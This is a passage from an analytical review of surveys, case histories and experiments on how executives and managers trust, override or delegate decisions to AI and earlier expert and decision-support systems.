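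The second explanation could make the executives' trust reasonable. A president may ask AI about tax law and shipping rates without being an expert in either, and it makes sense to trust AI over one's own judgment on subjects one knows little about. But the president is also less likely to notice a mistake than an engineer asking about a machine she designed, and the survey doesn't measure how often the trust was justified.

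Capgemini, a consultancy that sells AI services, found more caution among more senior people. Its research institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. About 48% had more than average trust in AI to support executive decisions. Chief executives, finance chiefs and operations chiefs trusted it least, while heads of strategy and human resources trusted it more than technology chiefs did.

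Capgemini defined trust as confidence that AI can perform tasks and support decisions reliably. That is a weaker requirement than Charter's, because people can think an adviser is reliable and still prefer their own judgment. The survey also asked what executives tend to do when AI contradicts them:

| Response when AI disagrees | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Explain their reasoning to the AI, examine its reasons and work toward a better decision | 39% |
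| Discuss the recommendation with their team and decide jointly | 27% |
| Have the AI redo the analysis or make a new recommendation | 17% |
| Override the recommendation | 16% |
| Follow the recommendation | 1% |

Most respondents said that when AI disagrees with them, they keep the question open. About one in six said they simply override the AI, and hardly anyone said they simply follow it. This is consistent with the Confluent survey, in which 70% of leaders said they second-guessed themselves when AI disagreed with them, because people can doubt themselves without changing their minds.

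The 1% does not measure how often executives end up following the AI after disagreeing with it. An executive who talks it over with the AI may adopt its original recommendation and remember this as a joint decision. Executives who have the AI redo the analysis could be making a sensible check, or they could be asking again until its recommendation matches their own. Experiments can record the person's first opinion, the advice and the final choice, but this kind of questionnaire does not.

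Executives may also have reasons to misreport their use of AI. Capgemini cites a study by the software company SAP in which 54% of top leaders admitted to hiding their use of AI. Among executives in Capgemini's own survey who preferred not to discuss their use publicly, 72% mentioned the risk to their reputation if a decision influenced by AI went wrong. But an executive whose board demands enthusiasm for AI has a reason to exaggerate. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

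### Advice for strategy, automation for operations

Capgemini's respondents mostly used AI to support decisions. For strategic choices such as mergers and entering new markets, 17% used it actively, meaning at several stages and as standard practice. Another 42% used it selectively and 31% were experimenting. Research, analysis and help with documents were the most common uses. In a more ambitious use, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has AI compare a draft strategy with competitors' plans and give the draft a letter grade.

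Executives used AI much less in front of their colleagues. Only 7% actively used it in all group meetings, and 23% used it in some. The political theories of Keen and Markus would predict this, since an executive who consults AI in private can choose which answers to share. But executives may simply have lacked suitable tools, since Microsoft and OpenAI began offering or testing group versions of their assistants only in October and November 2025, after the survey had ended. If executives still keep AI out of meetings when the tools work well for groups, the political explanation will look stronger.

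A few months later, between February and April 2026, IBM, which also sells AI, worked with Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and territories. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports that 64% were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on input from AI. This question is about advice, since the chief executive still makes the decision, and "input" could mean anything from a market forecast to a complete plan.

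IBM described the result as a major change since 2025, when 62% of chief executives said generative AI was too risky for their core business functions. We can't measure a change from these two results because the questions were different. A chief executive might refuse to let AI run the company's payments and still welcome AI advice on an acquisition.

IBM's most relevant figure on true delegation is the chief executives' estimate that AI already made 25% of operational decisions without human intervention. IBM's examples include updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments. Most of these would count as structured operational control in Gorry and Scott Morton's terms, an area where computers were already in use in 1971.

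The 25% is very approximate. If software changes the prices of 10,000 washing-machine parts overnight, a company could count that as 10,000 decisions or as one, and few chief executives are likely to have counted at all. They also expected the share to reach 48% by 2030, but their earlier forecasts give some reason for caution. In 2024, nearly half expected advanced AI to be used mainly for growth by 2026, but only 10% reported this in 2026. The difference is partly because IBM had changed its definition of advanced AI from generative AI to AI agents.

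Only 1% of executives in Capgemini's survey thought AI could make certain strategic decisions autonomously within one to three years. Executives may not predict this well, and they have an interest in the answer, but the gap between that 1% and IBM's 48% for operations is far too big to come from the choice of sample. Companies that have brought AI into the boardroom have so far given it an advisory role. The investment firm General Atlantic, for instance, added an AI called Ada to its five-person investment committee without giving it a vote.

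Ada agrees with the committee 80 to 90% of the time, according to Capgemini. Its advice could make a difference in the other 10 to 20% of cases, but Capgemini does not report whether Ada or the committee turned out to be right. General Atlantic's chief executive, Bill Ford, thought Ada lacked a human perspective but could become a voting member within ten years.

### What executives worry about

Capgemini also asked the executives about their concerns. Many more worried about having to answer for a decision than about the decision being bad, which may help explain why support is more acceptable than replacement. Legal and security risks worried 71% of them, and 69% worried about the difficulty of explaining decisions influenced by AI, but only 30% were concerned about making wrong decisions because of AI.

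This result is consistent with a lasting barrier, because even an executive with a more accurate system would still answer to the board. But better systems could ease some of the concern. Advice would be easier to explain if the system gave a clear and truthful account of its reasons. Security can improve too. A president who is secretly planning to sell a factory, for example, has good reason to want a private mode that keeps inputs confidential. About 61% of executives said such a mode would help them use AI in decisions, but only 13% said their organizations had one.

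Another 24% worried about pressure to prove that their own decisions were better than AI's, the least common of the ten concerns. Argyris predicted this kind of discomfort in 1971, before any computer could have caused it. Some executives felt that AI threatened their standing, but most did not report this worry. People may also be less willing to admit to it than to a worry about the law.

In BCG's survey, 41% of respondents put "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" among their top three risks, seven points lower than a year earlier. This answer combines two different worries. An executive can understand why a system cut production but have no way to stop it, and better explanations would help very little in that case. Another executive might be able to stop the system without knowing why it made the cut.

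### Who decides about AI

Survey results differ on how clear it is who makes a company's decisions about AI, including whether to delegate to it. BCG found that 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI, twice as many as a year earlier. Their colleagues seem less sure. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members.

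Board members may know better who is in charge, or they may see less of the disagreement about it. For example, a board can approve a policy that puts one person in charge and never learn that three departments are buying their own systems.

The Conference Board, a business research organization, found less confusion when it surveyed 775 leaders and interviewed 20. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 37% said ownership of leadership decisions related to AI was inconsistent or unclear. Nearly two-thirds worked at organizations that already used AI across several functions or had built it deeply into daily operations.

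IBM put similar questions to 1,667 leaders responsible for AI from April to June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). About 73% said their organizations had identified which decisions needed human oversight, but only 61% said the rights to make AI decisions were clearly defined and consistently applied. People who run AI programs probably find the rules clearer than their colleagues do, so 61% may be too high.

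Only 18% of chief AI officers had full control over investment in AI. IBM (2026) concluded that they are well placed to see where the technology creates value but seldom control the decisions needed to act on it. Three-quarters said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action driven by AI. Such delays can look like resistance, but some are presumably the checks working as intended.

Together, these surveys suggest that AI is valuable and that companies are poorly organized to use it. IBM, BCG and Capgemini benefit from that message because they sell help with both. This is a reason to be careful about how the figures are described, but not to dismiss the figures themselves. The Conference Board, which is not mainly an AI seller, found a similar lack of clarity.

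Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports on a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership team in the previous year. Of those organizations, 40% had changed their AI policy or framework in response. The answers are self-reported, and an incident could be anything from an embarrassing email to a serious loss, so some organizations that made no change may not have needed one.

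## What happened to expert systems and other advice tools after installation

Installed systems give firmer evidence than surveys, in which executives can say they trust a machine's advice without anyone checking what they do with it. Researchers could telephone the owner of a 1980s expert system years later and ask whether anyone still used it. Newer hiring and pricing tools store each recommendation beside the manager's decision, so researchers can count the overrides and see how they turned out. Most of the managers in these records worked well below the top of their companies, so the findings apply only partly to company presidents.

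### A third still in use after five years

By the early 1990s expert systems had disappointed investors. The market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted, and many vendors had failed. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced by telephone an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalog of commercial applications and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, but about a third continued to thrive.

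Gill started from an old list, which makes his result more reliable than a count of published successes. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use, but people usually write about a system when it is new and rarely report switching it off. If Gill's survival rate applied to those 440, only about 150 would have been running five years later. But companies replace ordinary software too, so a one-third survival rate doesn't prove that expert systems did worse than other programs of the same age.

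Gill's analysis suggested that many of the abandoned systems had short lives because of what Gill called managerial issues, not because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. The most important factors seemed to be that users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, it had trouble moving from development to maintenance, and its priorities changed.

A managerial problem can still be a contingent barrier if it depends on the technology of the time. Suppose the washing-machine company's expert system recommends cutting production when stock exceeds ten weeks' sales. The company then opens a second warehouse, so the limit should rise to fourteen weeks. If the only person who understands the program has left, the rule stays wrong and the planners stop using the system. In 1990 this would have looked like bad management, because nobody had trained a successor.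 With today's AI, a planner could explain the change to the system in ordinary language. Two of Gill's four factors, losing developers and trouble with maintenance, depended heavily on how hard the programs were to change.

Poor acceptance by users is more likely to reflect a lasting barrier. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, tested one possible reason for it on expert systems from the same period. According to research on job design, people are more motivated by work that gives them control and is less routine. Gill found that, as this research predicts, users were more likely to keep using systems that changed their work in these ways. A planner who used to work out the production plan may therefore dislike a system that leaves only the typing, even if its plans are better, but might welcome one that did the typing.

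### The packaging system at Mary Kay

A system could also disappear after doing everything its owners wanted. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes one at Mary Kay Cosmetics, where a team of managers and staff experts chose the packaging for new products and set their prices. A badly chosen container could discolor a product or let it leak. The team met over six weeks or more and often had to start again because a design was too expensive or technically impossible.

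Graduate students at the University of North Texas built a prototype expert system for free, and the company then paid $11,000 for a production version. It needed just over 40 rules, although one team member had expected about 500. At first the director of package development brought it to meetings on a portable computer and entered the data while the others watched. Everyone left with a printed copy of the recommendations and the reasons for them.

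The company had intended the system only to support the team's decisions, but it worked so well that the team stopped meeting to develop packaging and met only to approve the system's solution. This saved about four weeks per product, and nobody reported a design flaw in any package developed with the system.

Vedder and colleagues report no resistance at Mary Kay, although Argyris had predicted that executives would resist a system that worked this well. The managers apparently found it easy to give up most of the work. But they had less to lose than Argyris's executives, because few careers depend on choosing the right plastic for packaging, and the team still gave the final approval.

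Then the director left, and nobody took over as the system's champion. The company had not trained anyone to maintain it, and the IT department had hardly been involved. The team could not add the new rules it needed, so it went back to its old meetings. Vedder and colleagues blame management, and especially the lack of a new champion. But a system that any team member could update would have needed a champion much less. A count of abandoned expert systems would include this one, although its users had never decided that they chose packaging better than it did.

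### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2003), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, looked back at eight systems that they had helped to develop at Nokia's research center, starting between 1986 and 1990:

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Still in use, through a spin-off company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface still in use |
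| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Moved to another company in 1992, possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Designing cables | In trial use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Searching technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Analyzing farm loan applications | Possibly still in use at a Finnish bank |

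This survival rate cannot be compared with Gill's, because Nurminen and colleagues chose systems they considered successful. They had also built the systems, and may have judged them generously. The table does show why the end of a system's use is weak evidence that it was rejected. Nokia stopped using DXCON because the company's business in fixed telephone exchanges had shrunk, and by then the system had configured several hundred deliveries.

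Almost all of the systems ended up with much less automation than their developers had planned. RFT's developers had hoped to collect design rules from experienced engineers and pass them on to beginners. The prototype was easy to build, but updating the rules became a problem, and the automatic designs were not flexible enough. Engineers kept the part that let them draw and change circuits on a screen. Nokia Planner could automatically schedule a project to finish as early as possible, but its users mostly moved tasks by hand.

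Nurminen and colleagues concluded that expert users want to be in control and to understand a solution before they accept it, which fits Little's argument about models that managers could not follow. But they also found that users cared much less about control when the automatic answer was fully correct. MATIAS applied a few thousand rules about farm loans and subsidies for bank branch staff who were not specialists in them. Nurminen and colleagues wrote that such users rely on a tool's results more or less blindly.

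This suggests that the engineers wanted control partly because the advice needed correcting. If so, demand for control should fall somewhat as AI improves. But we can't be sure from this comparison, because the bank staff and the engineers differed in expertise as well as in the quality of the advice they received. A president deciding on a factory's output is as confident in his or her own experience as an engineer, and might want to adjust even a very good plan.

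The Nokia researchers also cite a study by Guimaraes, Yoon and Clevenson of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont. It found no evidence that management support made these systems more successful, which contradicts most lists of success factors. The likely reason is that most were very small systems, each built by one person, and an engineer who writes a small program for his or her own work does not need a senior manager to defend its budget.

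### Advising people and replacing them

Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000), in *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels*, distinguished systems that support a decision maker from systems that replace one. They reviewed many years of commercial experience and found that expert systems could effectively replace people in operational and tactical decisions, but had limitations in strategic ones. Tactical decisions correspond roughly to Anthony's management control. In a support role, expert systems could help users make better decisions, but only if the users acted on the advice.

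They also ran a pilot experiment in which they built one system of each kind for the same subject. The replacement system made decision making more efficient. The advisory system did not save its users time, although many had expected it to.

Suppose a planner needs 30 minutes to decide next week's production, and entering the data into a system takes five. If the system makes the decision, this saves 25 minutes. If it only advises, the planner enters the data, spends ten minutes reading the recommendation and still has to think about the decision. The planner then saves time only if the advice cuts the thinking time by more than half.

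AI that collects its own data removes the first five minutes, but the planner must still read and judge the advice. Executives may gladly spend that time if they want a better decision, but those who want a shorter day have a reason to stop checking, as the team at Mary Kay largely did. A company that introduces a system only to advise may therefore find after a year that the system is making most of the decisions. The pilot experiment alone is too small to show how often this happens.

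Edwards and colleagues also found that systems that advise the user and systems that replace the user need different knowledge bases. This makes sense, because an adviser can leave an unusual case to the user, whereas a replacement has to handle it or recognize that it can't. This difference also helps to explain the limitation at the strategic level, where most cases are unusual. That limitation was technical, since nobody could write the rules, so we can't infer from it whether presidents would have refused a system that made good strategic decisions.

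Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed UK organizations and found very little use of expert systems at any level, often in routine roles. They also interviewed 12 high-level managers in medium and large organizations about why organizations were reluctant and what might follow. The consensus was that UK firms might lose a lasting competitive advantage if they did not make the best use of the technology. These managers were evidently not hostile to expert systems in principle, but a manager can easily agree that British firms in general should do more without committing to use a system.

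d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in an earlier survey for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a British government program of computing research, pointed to misunderstanding and cost. They found that executives had widespread misconceptions about expert systems, and they hoped that the simple systems already running would correct them. Many people also feared high costs, although most British business applications ran on personal computers and did not need specialized workstations. Both barriers are contingent, and both could exist only in the minds of people who had not tried the systems.

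### Hiring against a test's advice

Managers who reject advice may know something the system does not. To find out, researchers need to see what happened after the override. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines this at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-center jobs.

The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after testing began. The median worker stayed only 99 days, even though the first weeks were paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Locations introduced the test at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. They found that testing lengthened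 stays by about 25%.

They then measured how often each manager went against the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower score while passing over someone with a higher one, and divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants:

exception rate = [*Y*ₕ × *G*ₙ + *R*ₕ × (*G*ₙ + *Y*ₙ)] / maximum possible

*G*, *Y* and *R* are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, with *h* for those hired and *n* for those not hired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was chosen ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. The most possible was 19, from hiring both reds and a yellow, so the rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average across the firms was 22% of the possible exceptions, which does not mean that managers went against the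 test in 22% of their hires.

Managers might make exceptions because an interview told them something useful. They might also like an applicant for reasons that do not matter to the firm, or be too confident in their own judgment. Hoffman and colleagues express this as a manager who values each applicant at

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, and *k* is how much that attraction counts. A manager with *k* = 0 makes exceptions only when private information justifies them, so managers who make more exceptions should get better workers. If they get worse ones, bias or error must be part of the reason.

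Managers who made more exceptions got worse hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed about 6% less time, even after the researchers adjusted for location and the mix of applicants. Among applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired in a later month, greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the red. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the exceptions produced more work per hour to make up for the shorter stays.

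The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. The result held in groups with many green applicants, where this is less of a problem. The researchers also warn that a manager's own impressions may be worth more in skilled work with complex tasks. These recruiters usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

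### Overrides that help and overrides that hurt

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a tool that made decisions from data. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

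A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need it. The merchant has little to add for a part with ten years of sales. If this is right, a blanket rule for or against overrides would waste money. The retailer would do better to let merchants override the tool for new parts and make overrides harder for old ones.

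The value of local knowledge also depends on the quality of the tool. Columbia Business School describes research on a company that let its salespeople adjust list prices. The researchers calculated that if the company had used the same information to set the best price for each market centrally, its profits could have been up to 27% higher than with the salespeople's adjustments. Nobody tested those prices on real customers, but the calculation shows that people can improve on a crude tool and still do worse than a good one. A manager who has successfully overridden a tool may therefore not keep doing so once the company upgrades it.

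Counts of overrides can also miss the influence managers have through a model's inputs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores on letting merchants change a forecast's inputs. Similarly, a president who dislikes a recommended production cut can raise the sales forecast by 10%, which makes the model recommend a higher output, and then follow its advice exactly.

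### Zara's country managers

The most senior people in these field studies set prices for the clothing retailer Zara. One manager in each country, with a small committee, decides how far to mark down clothes in the end-of-season sales. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied how these managers responded to a DSS that recommended a price for each category of clothes every week. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the DSS had raised revenue from the sales by 5.8%. Zara paid the managers in proportion to revenue, so it expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

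Many managers did not follow the prices recommended for Zara's stores. In the winter sales of 2010, managers responsible for countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices. Managers of franchises, who worked for separate companies, accepted 46.4%. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics firm whose experts were overriding a stock system more than 80% of the time a year after its installation.

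Zara's managers seem to have kept following their rule from before the DSS, which was to cut a price if the stock would otherwise last beyond the end of the sales. Suppose a country has 600 sweaters left, sells 100 a week at €20, and has four weeks to go. Under that rule, the manager would cut the price, because 200 sweaters would otherwise be left over. But if selling all 600 requires a price of €12, the cut brings in €7,200, while keeping the price at €20 brings in €8,000. The DSS would therefore keep the price at €20, and the manager would see 200 sweaters go unsold.

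The data fit this explanation. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to reject the recommended price for each extra week the stock would take to run out. They also tended to merge price categories faster than the DSS recommended, which left them with fewer prices to set. Algorithm aversion, a general preference for human judgment, would not by itself explain why the overrides clustered where the DSS disagreed with the old rule.

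When managers had more prices to set, those at Zara's own stores rejected more recommendations, while franchise managers rejected slightly fewer. A heavy workload can therefore lead people either to rely more on a machine or to fall back on their habits. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers at Zara's headquarters, who worked alongside one another, may have felt a need to prove themselves.

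Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it began to show each manager's revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices, which made no clear difference. A year later it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' acceptance rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with that of managers at Zara's own stores. The second change gave managers a way to tell whether they were doing well, but it did not explain how the program worked, which Little would have considered important.

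Zara made the changes everywhere at once, not as a randomized experiment, so something else may have affected the franchises that year. The franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations increased their acceptance by 15 points, and those who had accepted the most reduced theirs by almost five. Some of that would have happened anyway, because people with an unusually high or low score one year tend to be closer to average the next.

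### From country managers to presidents

None of these field studies involved a company president. The recruiters and merchants made routine decisions, and even Zara's country managers set hundreds of similar prices every week. But habit could affect a president too. Many of the country managers kept managing stock as they always had instead of using the system's good advice, even though they earned more when revenue rose. A president who has judged factories by their unsold stock for twenty years may keep doing so when advised by an AI that aims at profit.

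Presidents will find Zara's remedy harder to copy. A country manager could compare this week's result with the same week last year, but a president who closes a factory has no earlier closure of that factory to compare it with. Presidents also have more reason to override advice, because their decisions often resemble those about car parts with short sales histories. They may also know of plans that appear in no database, as Kotter found. When a president rejects advice, an outsider often won't be able to tell whether the president is acting on private knowledge or out of habit.

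Companies also have less power to correct a president than a recruiter. If recruiters' exceptions lead to bad hires, the firm can limit those exceptions, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest it might. Only the board could limit a president in this way, and it would usually have far fewer decisions to judge by.

A company can also change how much people delegate by changing what happens when they do nothing. At the online retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. At Zara the manager had to confirm each price. People can be slow to intervene even when they are allowed to. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let its local managers set prices, and they did not start for two months. If the washing-machine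 company lets an AI set production unless the president objects within a day, a busy president may delegate most of the plan without deciding to trust the AI.

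## Experiments on when people accept a machine's advice

In an experiment, researchers can change the quality of the advice, the screen or whether people get advice at all, while holding the rest constant. They can even decide whether the advice is right. A record of overrides rarely shows what managers would have done under different conditions. But the participants in experiments are usually students or online volunteers with little at stake.

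### Business games with and without a computer

By the late 1980s, most claims that a decision support system (DSS) improved decisions rested on anecdotes and case studies, and the few laboratory experiments had conflicting results. In *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (1988), Sharda, Barr and McDonnell tested the claim in two classes of a business strategy course. Teams of three students ran imaginary companies for eight weeks, and only the teams in one class had a DSS for financial analysis.

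The teams with the DSS earned significantly more, and their profits varied less. They took longer to decide at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week. An executive who tried such a system for an afternoon would have seen only the extra work. Every team in a class worked under the same conditions, so some other difference between the classes could explain part of the result.

Affisco and Chanin (1990), in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*, describe two attempts to repeat the finding. In the first, with 20 teams, a DSS made no significant difference, but the teams received it halfway through the game, without training, and had only half an hour of computer time per session. In the second, 16 teams played for two simulated years, and half of them had from the start a system for ordering materials and scheduling production. The teams with the system did no better in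 the first year but had significantly lower manufacturing costs in the second.

Affisco and Chanin then questioned the students. Two teams assigned to work without a computer had secretly built their own spreadsheets. Two teams with the DSS had printed its output to satisfy the instructor but worked out their decisions on paper. When the researchers reclassified these four teams by what they had done, the difference in manufacturing costs was no longer significant, but the teams with computer support still had higher earnings relative to the cost of the goods they sold.

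The two teams that only pretended to use the DSS would have counted as users in a survey or a log. The two that built spreadsheets were clearly willing to use a computer, but they needed it mainly to prepare financial statements.

Affisco and Chanin also summarize a 1986 experiment by Goslar, Green and Hughes with 43 sales and marketing staff from 19 companies. Access to a DSS had no significant effect on their performance, confidence or how they made decisions. The participants could use the system only through trained operators, so the experiment may be better evidence about using a DSS through staff than about using one directly.

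### Saving effort

In two experiments on choosing between alternatives, reported in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, Todd and Benbasat (1992) found that people with a computer aid used no more information than people without one. Designers had assumed that people with more computing power would analyze a problem more deeply. Recordings of participants thinking aloud showed that those with the aid instead behaved as if saving effort was an important goal.

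Suppose the president of the washing-machine company has ten possible sites for a warehouse and eight facts about each. Without a program, the president might rule out the five most expensive sites and compare only the rest. A program could weigh all 80 facts, but the president may just use it to rule out the expensive sites faster. This may be reasonable, because a slightly better site may not be worth an extra hour of the president's time.

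If people mainly want to save effort, they will use a more thorough method when it is also the easiest. AI can make the thorough method the easiest by comparing all ten sites without anyone having to enter the data, but a president who wants to save effort may not check the answer.

### A system that almost everyone obeyed

Forgionne and Kohli (2000), in *Management Support System Effectiveness*, went further and gave people recommendations. In their experiment, 34 students each ran a simulated company for four quarters. They set the price, marketing budget, research spending and plant investment, and had to forecast the economy and a competitor's behavior. The students first used a basic DSS that calculated profit from their inputs. A week later, they used a "management support system", which added an EIS with forecasts and an expert system that recommended prices and marketing budgets.

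The 16 graduate students went from an average loss of about $57,000 per run to a profit of $6.45 million. The 18 undergraduates went from a loss of $3.81 million to a profit of $2.64 million. All the students asked for the recommendations, and nearly all accepted them. The few who ignored them earned significantly less than the rest.

These gains are larger than such a system could bring a real company. The expert system's rules came partly from the game's own computer code, so the students had something close to an answer key. They also always used the fuller system second, after more practice, although they had already trained for most of a semester.

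The high rate of acceptance is more informative. The students' profits counted toward their grades, nobody expected them to know the market better than a computer, and no colleagues lost influence when they took its advice. An executive might have resisted the same recommendations for reasons these students did not have.

With the better system, profits rose by about $6.5 million per run, but the students' average rating of the system's effectiveness on a ten-point scale fell from 8.1 to 7.4 among graduates and from 8.1 to 7.8 among undergraduates. Executives' satisfaction with a system may therefore be a poor measure of how much it helps them.

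### Losing faith after a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm even after seeing that the algorithm performs better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), where "algorithm" includes any forecasting formula or rule.

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers, using facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

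People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not clearly reduce people's confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in three more experiments, including two in which people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors in that task were almost twice as large as the model's. In three of the four experiments, seeing the model perform made people significantly less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than the human.

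The model for business students was wrong by about 23 places out of 100 on average, and people were wrong by about 27. Someone who sees an error that large could easily think they can do better. More accurate AI will make fewer such errors, so this barrier partly depends on how accurate the AI is. But no system can predict next year's washing-machine sales exactly, and a president who expects it to will always have a reason to ignore its advice.

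### A little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted either high school students' percentiles on a math test or the states' airline rankings. Some had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. Others could make limited changes to the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

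| Participants and task | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could make limited changes |
|---|---|---|
| 288 in a laboratory, test scores | 32% | 73–76% |
| 1,040 online, airline rankings | 47% | 75–77% |
| 816 online, test scores | 47% | 68–71% |

The amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts had little effect on whether they chose to use it. In the third experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 68% chose it when they could adjust by only two. Those allowed two percentiles changed the forecasts by only about 1.3 on average.

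People who could adjust each forecast by a small amount generally predicted better than those offered the fixed model, because more of them used the model. But in the airline experiment, people who could change half of the forecasts as much as they liked did no better than those offered the fixed model. In a fourth experiment, with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more forgiving of errors.

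A manager who accepts a fixed model comes close to letting it replace their judgment, while one who can adjust its output is closer to receiving support. The experiments suggest that a company could get most of the benefit of replacement by leaving the manager a little discretion. For example, the washing-machine company might let AI set production but allow the president to change the plan by up to 2%.

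But those participants were predicting strangers' test scores for a small bonus. A president who objects to making the 500 layoffs a plan requires is unlikely to be satisfied with the power to reduce the number to 490.

### The opposite preference

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments and found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They measured this with the weight of advice:

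weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects to sell 10,000 machines, an algorithm's forecast is 8,000, and the planner changes the estimate to 9,000. The planner has moved halfway toward the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. If the same advice from a person would have moved the estimate only to 9,500, its weight would be 0.25.

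Logg's finding that people are initially willing to listen to an algorithm is mostly compatible with the findings on algorithm aversion, because the studies asked people to do different things. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes. In all four of their experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts were, on average, more confident in the model than in the human.

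The choices also differed, because people weighing advice can combine it with their own opinion, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments had to rely entirely on one forecaster. The 2018 experiments show how much less attractive that requirement made the algorithm. People also seem to mind more when an algorithm would replace their own forecasts than when it would replace someone else's. Dietvorst and colleagues compared two of the 2015 experiments and found that participants were more likely to choose the model over another person than over themselves, but noted that comparisons between separate experiments need caution.

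An executive may therefore welcome a new AI adviser and then drop it after one embarrassing forecast. Logg and colleagues also found that people gave too little weight to advice in general, so an executive can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still listen too little to both.

### ChatGPT and a share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a Harvard Business Review experiment with more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with their peers. Those who used ChatGPT ended up more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate than those who talked to peers.

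The accuracy result is the weakest part, because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month. If the price had jumped, the optimists would probably have been more accurate. Some of the difference may also have come from peers making one another more cautious.

The optimism may have come from the AI itself. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models forecasting short-term returns extended recent trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen a great deal, so a model with these biases would have predicted a further rise with high confidence.

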